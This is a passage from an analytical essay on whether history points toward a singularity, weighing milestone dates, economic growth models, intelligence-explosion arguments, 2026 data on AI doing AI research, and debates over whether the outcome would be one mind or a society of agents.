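The end date depends on only a few points. Moving it by 20 years changes the time remaining after the first complex cells by one part in 100 million, so nearly all the information about the date comes from the last few centuries. It is also hardest to say which events from those centuries will count as milestones. Panov, for example, measured his last gap between milestones from the information revolution of 1950 to the end of the Communist bloc. Using his own method, he got an end date of 2004 from the same list that gave Korotayev 2027.

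### A curve that slows down

Modis never thought that his milestones led to a singularity. According to Korotayev, he thinks change was fastest around 2000 and will now slow. He has in mind an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. Ownership of a new appliance in a town often follows this curve. Few households have one at first, then sales take off, and eventually almost everyone who wants one has bought it.

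In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. The rate is still 99% of its original value at 1% of the ceiling and 90% at 10%, so an observer would have trouble telling early growth from exponential growth. The amount added each year peaks at the halfway point, where the growth rate has dropped by half. The physicist David LePoire, whom Korotayev quotes, applies this to knowledge and concludes that at the turning point people have made only half of the discoveries they will ever make. LePoire expects slowing because energy costs more, physics yields fewer fundamental discoveries and societies have to spend more on protecting the environment.

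These two readings give different dates for the milestones after 1995. Starting from Modis's last milestone in that year, Korotayev's formula puts the next ones at about 2012, 2020 and 2024, with another due in 2026. If change instead follows a symmetrical S-curve centred on 2000, the milestones of 1995 and 1950 have counterparts in 2005 and 2050, with none in between. Someone impressed by AI could find a candidate for each date in the first series, while a sceptic might see one long development or none at all. Since nobody has a rule for what counts as a milestone, we can't tell from the years since 1995 which reading is right.

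### Growth in separate modes

Economic data avoid some of this trouble, because economists can estimate total production at each date without deciding which inventions were important. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson uses estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) going back two million years. He describes this history as a series of growth modes, and in each mode the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate.

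A new mode of growth can start long before anyone notices it. Suppose an old economy has a size of 1,000 and doubles every 900 years, while a new one has a size of 1 and doubles every 15 years. After a century, the new one still makes up less than a tenth of the total. Half a century later, it is about as large as the old one, and the total is growing much faster even though neither economy's growth rate has changed.

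Hanson tried two versions. One adds the modes together, as in this example. The other, which he prefers, lets modes help or displace each other, so some changeovers are gradual and others sharp. He also included the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison, although brain size is not an economic quantity.

| Mode | Doubling time in the preferred version | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doubling time in the simple sum |
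|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 860 years |
| Unnamed mode from 1730 | | | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | 15 years |

Hanson estimated the doubling time of the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up over industry would be similar to earlier speed-ups. The industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing by the speed-up from hunting to farming (246) gives a doubling time of 1.3 weeks, dividing by the speed-up from farming to industry (144) gives 2.3 weeks, and using the speed-up from brains to hunting gives 2.1 weeks. In an example where the next mode becomes noticeable in 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor within six years than it had in the previous two million.

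The close agreement of the three figures is misleading. With the simple sum, the same reasoning gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years, mostly because the industrial revolution becomes two smaller steps. Hanson (1998) had put the range at one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message announcing the project. The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode expanded the economy by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Measuring the expansion differently gives 2067 or 2075. In the last version of the paper, from December 2000, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new and much faster mode within a century.

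Hanson also checked how well his models would have worked in 1900. Using only the earlier data, the simple sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth. It got the doubling time of industry almost exactly right but was off by 40 years on when industry would take over. If past growth is a guide to a future mode, it is probably more reliable for estimating how fast that mode would grow than when it would begin.

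Growth within each mode is exponential, so a new mode would be a break in pace but not a divergence. An infinite series of ever-faster modes could still diverge. If every mode lasted ten doublings and each was 150 times faster than the last, a mode with a doubling time of two weeks would take 20 weeks, the next would take less than a day and the one after that less than ten minutes. All later modes would fit into a few more seconds. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect such an infinite series, and suspects that growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

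### Growth along a single curve

Other economists see one continuous acceleration instead of Hanson's steps. Michael Kremer gave the classic explanation in a 1993 paper. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. For most of history, better techniques led to larger populations, not higher incomes, because families had more surviving children until income fell back to subsistence. Each gain in population therefore sped up the next. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population size. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar pattern for world product.

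Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to world product since 10,000 BC. His model can be written, leaving out random shocks and a small term for decay, as

g = s × yᴮ

where y is world product, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does, as Kremer found for population. Any value above zero leads to a divergence. Roodman's estimate is 0.55, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46% with each doubling of the economy.

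Roodman added random shocks to his model because real history includes plagues and lucky inventions, and he hoped they would make infinite world product possible rather than inevitable. It remained almost certain, since half of the simulated histories starting from world product in 2019 reach infinity by 2047, and the chance that one never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. In an account for Open Philanthropy, where he worked, Roodman puts the 95% range for the median date at 16 years either side. The date is much less certain when the model starts earlier, and it could not have reliably predicted the early 21st century from ancient Egypt. When Roodman ran it from 10,000 BC, half the histories reached infinity by 1527, but one of the 20 he plotted did so before 3000 BC, and others still had not by AD 5000.

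Roodman treats the result of infinite output as a sign that an economy which feeds its own growth is unstable, not as something that will literally happen. He shows that this instability can also make output fall. In one simulation, he added a stock of natural resources that production depletes and that recovers slowly. Output began to explode as before, but then the resources collapsed and output fell to almost nothing.

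### How much the early data can bear

If growth has followed a single curve, it was already speeding up between the rise of farming and the industrial revolution, whereas in Hanson's series of modes it was roughly steady over that period, apart from fluctuations. Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and doubted that the estimates are good enough to tell which is right.

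The historical estimates are certainly rough. Roodman uses error margins of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Most published population series copy or adjust earlier ones, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are right. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, the historians behind the most popular series, joked that they had "not often" pulled numbers out of the sky. Roodman assumes an income of 400 dollars a year per person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and he fills many gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his average income falls slightly across the Black Death, although historians think incomes in Europe rose.

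Roodman tested whether such errors matter by raising or lowering all the early figures together, with the largest changes in the earliest years. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This supports the overall acceleration, which nobody disputes, since the economy once took many centuries to double and now takes about two decades. But the test largely preserves the pattern of the early figures, so it provides little evidence about whether growth rose smoothly or in steps.

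For the earliest period, Garfinkel prefers archaeologists' estimates of population change, which are based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. These estimates suggest that farming brought a distinct acceleration in each of several regions. In the discussion below the post, Garfinkel considers Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to a single curve, but he thinks it more likely that growth within each era was irregular and stayed below some upper limit. He also objects that Kremer's regressions show only that population growth had increased, which everyone already knew.

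Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against B = 1, whereas any value above zero is enough for a divergence. He also defended Kremer for testing an explicit statistical model, unlike most writers on the subject. But he was open to Garfinkel's main point and wrote that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". His own model had given him reason to think so. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual world product in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even after the model had taken account of the earlier growth. Nineteenth-century growth therefore looks like a break in pace rather than part of a smooth acceleration.

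Productivity data also suggest that change has sped up in steps. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 1 a year, growth is 1% at first and 0.5% by the time productivity reaches 200. The yearly amount rarely changes, but he finds that it increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

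### The decades since 1960

Recent growth is a harder test for all these models, because the data are good and the predictions differ. In Roodman's equation, the time left before infinity is 1/(B × g) years, where g is the annual growth rate. For infinity to arrive in 2047, 28 years after 2019, the world economy should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, with B at 0.55. It grew by an average of 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling in size. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

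Under the same formula, a predicted date can keep retreating, because if growth stays at 3.7%, infinity is always 49 years away. Roodman's estimate moved much like this. His model's median date for the explosion was 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. Kelly aimed his objection at milestone charts, but it also describes the growth model fairly well for as long as growth fails to accelerate.

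Since 2019, the world economy has fallen further behind a curve that ends in 2047. To be on that curve, it would have to be nearly 70% larger in 2026 than in 2019, but by the usual estimates it was only about a fifth larger by 2025. After the pandemic slump of 2020 and the rebound of 2021, growth settled at a little over 3% a year. Full figures for 2026 do not exist yet, but the economy would need to grow by around 40% that year to catch up.

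Hanson's models fit better, though not perfectly. The simple sum implies that world product should have grown about 2.4-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the preferred version implies about 2.7-fold because it assumes industrial growth was still accelerating. World product actually doubled. But Hanson's data include an allowance of roughly 0.7% a year for improvements in the quality of goods, and adding the same allowance raises the actual growth to 2.3-fold. The record therefore roughly fits a steady mode with a doubling time of about 15 years, but not one still accelerating towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

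In the additive model, productivity growth should slowly decline in percentage terms unless the yearly gain steps up again. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods, and reports that it also matches professional forecasts. Productivity therefore shows no sign of the rising growth rate that a divergence requires. The whole economy could still grow faster, because total output also rises with the number of workers or machines.

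The change probably happened because one link in Kremer's loop has broken. Richer families used to have more surviving children but now have fewer. Births per woman fell worldwide from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. New ideas still raise output, but the extra output no longer adds inventors at the old rate. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for growth to take off again, since machines might do the work that a larger population once did.

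### The dates so far

Researchers have been calculating end dates for more than a century.

| Who and when | Data | Date of the infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Human history | 1921 or 2025, by two methods |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population to 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson, 2000 | World product, single curve for comparison | 2004 |
| Panov, 2003 | His own milestones | 2004 |
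| Korotayev, 2018 | Panov's and Modis's milestones | 2027 and 2029 |
| Roodman, 2020 | World product to 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, 2020 | World product to 2019 | 2047 |

Several of these dates have passed without incident, and von Foerster's is weeks away as of October 2026. The later ones extend a trend that no longer holds, since population left it in the early 1970s and world product has fallen further behind it since 1960. Hanson's single curve also fitted much worse than his modes, with an average error of 10% against 1.8%. Korotayev is probably right that the cluster of dates around the early 21st century marks the end of an acceleration. The acceleration was real, since it appears in population figures, which do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. But neither record gives good evidence that it was leading to a divergence.

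The evidence for breaks in pace is much better than the evidence that change has been speeding up toward a date. The industrial revolution stands out in Roodman's model, Hanson's model and Philippon's productivity data, although each was built on different assumptions. The case that farming was also a break rests on poorer data, but the change was far larger, with the economy's doubling time falling from perhaps 200,000 years to about 900. If machines pushed growth well outside the range of the past two centuries, that would be a break in pace with at least two precedents.

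## How self-improving AI would differ from earlier transitions

A machine that could do AI research would bring a change of mechanism, because it could improve the thing that does the research. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but people designed the better engines, with brains much like those of the first farmers. Whether self-improving AI would also bring a break in pace, or even a divergence, depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

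### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) argues for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. The argument has five steps when written out in full.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
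4. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one still, and so on.

Good left the fourth step unstated, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplied it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) also divided the path into three stages. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that all three will arrive in that order unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them. He allows centuries for the first stage and decades for each of the others, which is slow compared with other forecasts on the subject.

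Good's steps lead to an endless series of better machines, but they do not determine how much better each one is. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 73rd is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gain starts at 10% and halves each time, the series is still endless, but no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer.

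Chalmers closes this gap with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he argues that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single comparison from the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, so it can't show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad is right that the example is weak evidence, though the thesis could still be true.

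Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which faster computers design still faster ones. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Each generation would then take half as long as the last, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years.

In this example, the machines' speed grows much faster than their intelligence. With less than a day and a half of the four years left, they are about a thousand times as fast as the first but only 2.6 times as intelligent. To become a thousand times as intelligent, they would have to run almost 10²² times as fast. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out an infinite series, and his main definition of the singularity doesn't require one.

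### Brains and natural selection

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares self-improving AI with the evolution of the human brain. He describes natural selection as a steady pressure from outside. An intelligent hominid might have had more children, but it could not use its intelligence to choose their mutations. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading, and doing so takes hundreds of generations, however clever its carriers are.

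Human inventors work far faster than evolution, but until now they have not been able to use the knowledge and wealth produced by farming, science and computers to add neurons to their brains or make those neurons fire faster. An AI could run on more processors or faster ones, or rewrite its own methods of thinking. Yudkowsky expects better methods of thinking to matter most, because even a large group of chimpanzees cannot do the work of a human scientist.

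He also thinks intelligence could go far above the human level. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and he estimates that physics would allow thinking at least a million times as fast. At that speed, a year of thought would take 31 seconds. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests that the brain's methods are also far from ideal.

One reply is that earlier transitions also changed how evolution works. Sex brings together useful mutations that arose in different individuals. Learning lets an animal find in one lifetime a solution that selection among genes would take many generations to reach, and culture lets its descendants start from that solution. Yudkowsky accepts that sex was a fundamental innovation in evolution, and claims only that nothing comparable happened while mammal brains were evolving. He also imagines a graph of how quickly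 order has arisen on Earth, with two sudden jumps, one for the beginning of life and one for the human mind. If self-improving AI is as important as those two, it would be the third jump on his graph.

Agüera y Arcas argues that feedback runs through the whole series of major transitions, with each one making the next come sooner. In his account, living things that predict the world better are also better learners, and part of what they learn is how to learn, so they "go meta" more readily. He denies that the growing frequency of transitions is only an illusion caused by our hazy view of the distant past.

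The idea works well for the later steps. Nervous systems made learning possible, learning made culture possible, and culture changes much faster than genes. It is harder to see what chromosomes or mitochondria contributed to learning. The recent steps in his series are also close together largely because he added farming, cities and industry, which biologists' lists do not include.

Earlier transitions therefore also had feedback between one improvement and the next, and AI would differ from them there only in degree. It would differ in kind because it could redesign itself. Sex and nervous systems changed the later course of evolution, but no organism examined them and decided to try another version. Culture comes closest, since people founded universities and laboratories partly to make more discoveries, but every improvement in scientific methods still had to work through the same kind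 of brain. An AI that could do its own research could improve the researcher as well as the methods. A small equation helps to show how much this would quicken the pace.

### Feedback below, at and above 1

Let I be a machine's ability to do AI research, let t be time in years, and let c and r be constants. A simple model of self-improvement has the same form as Roodman's equation for economic growth, with r in place of 1 + B:

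dI/dt = cIʳ

The exponent r measures how strongly present ability affects the speed of further improvement. If r is zero, ability grows by the same amount each year, as it would under a steady pressure from outside. Starting from I = 1, the solution is

I = [1 + (1 − r)ct]^(1/(1 − r))

except when r is exactly 1, which gives the exponential I = e^(ct). The table uses c = 0.1, so each machine starts by improving at 10% a year.

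| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When r is below 1, the machine keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. When r is above 1, the model diverges after 1/[c(r − 1)] years. If c is 0.1 per year, that takes 20 years with r = 1.5 and 100 years with r = 1.1, so people would have plenty of warning if r were only slightly above 1.

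The value of c matters as well as r. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had been enough to produce the same ratio, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Both reactions are exponential, with r equal to 1, so a fast cycle is enough to cause an explosion in the ordinary sense, even without a divergence.

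Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution gives a rough idea of r. If each improvement in brains had needed ten times as much selection as the last, he would expect the path from *Homo erectus* to modern humans to have taken far longer than the path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He concludes that intelligence has risen in proportion to the total amount of selection, or somewhat faster. He then asks what would happen if a mind did the work of improving itself.

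Here r is the power of intelligence that sets how fast intelligence grows. If a self-improving AI works at a rate proportional to its intelligence, r depends on how intelligence rises with the total work done. It is 1 if intelligence rises in proportion to the work, 1.5 if it rises with the square of the work, and zero if it rises with the square root. Yudkowsky allows that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, which could account for the faster-than-proportional part of the record. If so, his evidence supports exponential growth, perhaps very fast, but not a divergence. His evidence is also about brains, and engineers may find some steps easier or harder than natural selection did.

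### Ideas, experiments and computing power

Two things determine r. As a machine improves, it brings more ability to each problem, but the problems that remain tend to be harder. Suppose its effective research effort rises as Iᵃ, and the effort needed for each further 1% of improvement rises as Iᵇ. The growth rate then changes as Iᵃ⁻ᵇ, which means that

r = 1 + a − b

Progress speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if b is larger than a. If they are equal, growth is exponential. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same opposition in words: self-improvement speeds progress up, while diminishing returns slow it down. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil was once asked why his chart showed computers improving at the same pace even after they had a billion times the power of a human brain. His answer was close to the equal case: the work might get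 harder just as fast as the machines got better at it. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two should match, although he adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot.

Thorstad's case against the singularity is largely that b is high and a is low. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry increased its research effort 18-fold. Thorstad expects AI research to get harder in the same way, and he argues that replacing the human researchers would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

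The chip figures give an estimate of b. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times over that period. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 14% for each doubling, which makes b roughly 0.2. If computers had been doing the research, progress would have sped up despite the diminishing returns as long as each doubling of their capacity added more than 14% to their research output, which is not a demanding requirement. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this alone does not keep r below 1.

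The same figures are relevant to Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2014) calculates a machine's rate of progress by dividing the design effort applied to it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. He gets a divergence by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, citing the steady doubling of computer performance under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort was not constant and concludes that recalcitrance in hardware has been rising. But while effort grew 18-fold, 21 doublings multiplied capacity by about two million, so the effort needed for each added unit of capacity fell more than 100,000-fold. Recalcitrance rose only if improvement is measured in percentages instead of units. Thorstad's correction therefore barely weakens Bostrom's claim about hardware. His stronger point is that intelligence does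 not improve as fast as hardware.

Thorstad supports that point with research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially, while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

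This could bring the loop to a halt. Suppose research ability equals the number of times the hardware has doubled. The second doubling raises ability from 1 to 2, a gain of 100%, but the eleventh raises it from 10 to 11, a gain of 10%. If each doubling needs 14% more effort than the last, progress speeds up until about the eighth doubling, then slows. An observer who measured r during the first few doublings would wrongly forecast that progress would accelerate to infinity.

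However, what counts as "a steady amount" depends on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that a fixed gap in points means the same chance of winning at any level. A player who gains 400 points every decade multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about ten each decade, so the odds grow exponentially while the rating rises steadily. Better software also contributes to improvement, along with hardware. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of about 2,700, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Nobody knows which scale is right for measuring the ability to do AI research, and r can't be determined without one.

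Bottlenecks lower r by reducing a. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow part may be an experiment or the construction of a chip factory. In Chalmers's example, if thinking could be no more than a million times as fast as at the start, the machines would reach that limit after about 20 generations, when they would be only 6.7 times as intelligent as the first. The next 53 generations, enough to make them a thousand times as intelligent, would take less than an hour. But if each generation also had to wait a month for experiments, those 53 generations would take more than four years.

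Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent agent looks for ways around an obstacle. He expects a self-improving AI to start with its own software, since better programs need no new factories. That is plausible for some improvements, but developers of large models also have to test ideas by training systems, which takes time on scarce chips. If chip supply is the limit, smarter researchers would mostly add to the experiments waiting to be run.

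Thorstad also emphasises physical limits. Chips already give off so much heat that designers struggle to pack in more transistors, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but thinks the human brain is probably nowhere near them. Yudkowsky estimates that each operation in the brain gives off about a million times as much heat as physics requires. Physical limits therefore rule out infinite growth but still allow machines far more capable than humans.

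Thorstad's remaining objection is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The claim he has in mind is that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. His objection is fair against a takeoff within days but weaker against slower versions, because ability that doubled every two years would still grow a thousandfold in 20 years, and transistor counts doubled at roughly that pace for half a century.

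His objections are strong against divergence but much weaker against a break in pace. Even with the bottleneck in his example, research could run ten times as fast, which would compress a century of progress into a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says AI could bring a century of progress in just a few years. Its concern is that hard decisions would arrive in quick succession, which could happen without any quantity going to infinity.

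### AI doing AI research in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how work had changed at the company, which develops the Claude models. Until 2023, people wrote all the code. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit entire files. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in *RSI Is the New AGI* on deeplearning.ai, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent in early 2025, and the amount of code per person has grown eightfold.

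In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising. OpenAI has published a different measure, the daily cost of its researchers' use of coding agents. For the median researcher, this rose from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars by late August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduced the measure on his blog. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

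All these figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work. The figures measure how much AI takes part in research, not how much faster the research goes. If writing code takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. The real gain is probably smaller, since eight times as much code is unlikely to be eight times as useful. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

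An outside measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, also shows no clear speed-up from AI's growing role. The research institute Epoch AI, which builds the index from the results of many tests, found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code when that change came. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, and Epoch's figures show roughly the same rate throughout, while AI took over most of the coding. A point on the index is not a natural unit, so steady growth in points could hide accelerating growth in something else.

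Growth in computing power could explain much of this progress without any self-improvement. World Commerce Review cites an Epoch estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or more than a hundredfold in four years. Investors paid for the chips, and their money is an external input in the feedback equation. Progress that depends on it would slow if they stopped paying, however much of the code AI was writing.

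Economists have begun to study when AI self-improvement could sustain itself. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists. The paper uses a series of simple models to examine how AI may speed up AI research. In a research note introducing it, the two researchers explain that AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and that they want to know whether to expect this growth to accelerate (METR, 2026).

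AI's contribution to AI research could be large even if the rate of progress is steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without more research effort, and AI may be supplying some of that extra effort. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to estimate how fast AI would have improved since 2024 with the same chips and staff, but with people still writing all the code.

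## Whether the outcome is one mind, a society or a replacement

An intelligence explosion could leave one machine in control, spread power among many machines and people, or replace people. Each outcome would involve a change of mechanism, because machines would do much of the thinking that only people do now, but living in each would be very different. Some writers think the major transitions show which outcome to expect.

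### The case for a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that people have wrongly pictured the singularity as a single giant mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence. They expect the next leap to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with humans if AI follows the path of earlier major transitions.

They argue mainly from history that each earlier leap in intelligence produced a new social unit that could think better than its members. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, not as their habitats became harder to live in. Language then let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate work over longer periods than any one person could manage. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how the accounts served the wider economy, but the system worked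 anyway. They see large language models as continuing this sequence, because developers train them on the written record of human social life.

Evans and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI, which they call "centaurs". One person might direct many AI agents, or one agent might serve many people. Agents can already copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. The authors imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, so that intelligence grows like a city. They also want institutions in which AI systems check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

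The scribe is a good example of a system that can do more than its members understand. Primates are a weaker example because, on the usual account, life in large groups favoured animals with bigger brains, so individual minds improved along with the groups. History supports the claim that intelligence often grows through social life, but not the stronger claim that earlier leaps left individual minds unchanged. The difference matters because an AI could add to its own hardware far more easily than a primate could enlarge its brain.

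### Arguments inside one model

Evans and colleagues also rely on a study that two of them co-wrote about reasoning models. Developers train these models to write out their working before they answer, and reward them for correct answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and logic to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four conventional chat models. For each reasoning model, the chat models included one built from the same base model. The researchers then used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count signs of conversation in the working, such as a question followed by an answer or a clash between two points of view.

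The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often these signs appeared in the reasoning models' working. Kim and colleagues adjusted the figures for the length of the working and for differences between problems.

| Sign of conversation | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| A question and its answer | 35 | 46 |
| A shift of perspective | 21 | 38 |
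| Reconciliation of conflicting views | 19 | 34 |

Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini could tell voices apart by giving it 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely followed the true numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.86. In debates with four speakers, it matched 69% of the text to the right speaker.

They then intervened in a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek-R1. They identified a pattern in its internal activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", which occur mostly in conversation. They strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Across 1,024 problems, strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening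 it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

Another experiment tested whether conversational habits appear without being taught. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its written reasoning included more self-questioning and conflict between approaches.

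They also prepared some copies of the model with solutions written as dialogues, and others with solutions to the same problems in a single voice. After 40 steps of training on Countdown, the dialogue version reached about 38% accuracy and the single-voice version 28%. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. But a copy of Qwen that had neither preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version, and developed its own conversational habits during training.

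These are good reasons to think that conversation-like working can help a model reason, but they don't fully support Evans and colleagues' statement that it "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models. The evidence about the large models is correlational, and the interventions used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on one arithmetic game. Weakening the surprise pattern made the working less conversational but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen conversational patterns, accuracy rose only about 4 points more than when they strengthened random patterns of other kinds. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stopping to reconsider, which people often do in conversation but can also do alone.

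### From one model to many agents

Even if internal debate fully explained the models' success, that would be weak evidence about whether the future will hold many minds or one. Vinge's superhuman machine could reason in dialogue and still be a single machine, just as a novelist who writes an argument between two characters is still one person. The voices in a model's reasoning share one network, one training process and one owner, who can switch them all off at once. Kim and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether this reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

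The findings might even count against a role for people. Human teams benefit from members who notice different mistakes, and a model that can supply its own critics makes human critics less necessary. Evans and colleagues would need evidence that groups of people and AI keep outperforming AI alone as the models improve, which a study of the models' private reasoning can't provide.

The number of agents is also a poor guide to how widely power is spread. A company may run ten thousand copies of a model that all share one set of goals. If each copy had a different owner who could change its goals, power would be much more widely spread, even though the number of agents would be the same.

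### What happens to the parts

Under the narrow definition of a major transition, past transitions are an odd precedent for a lasting society. An animal is a society of cells, but it is also one individual with one mind. If people and AI agents went through such a transition, their society would be a stage on the way to a single unit.

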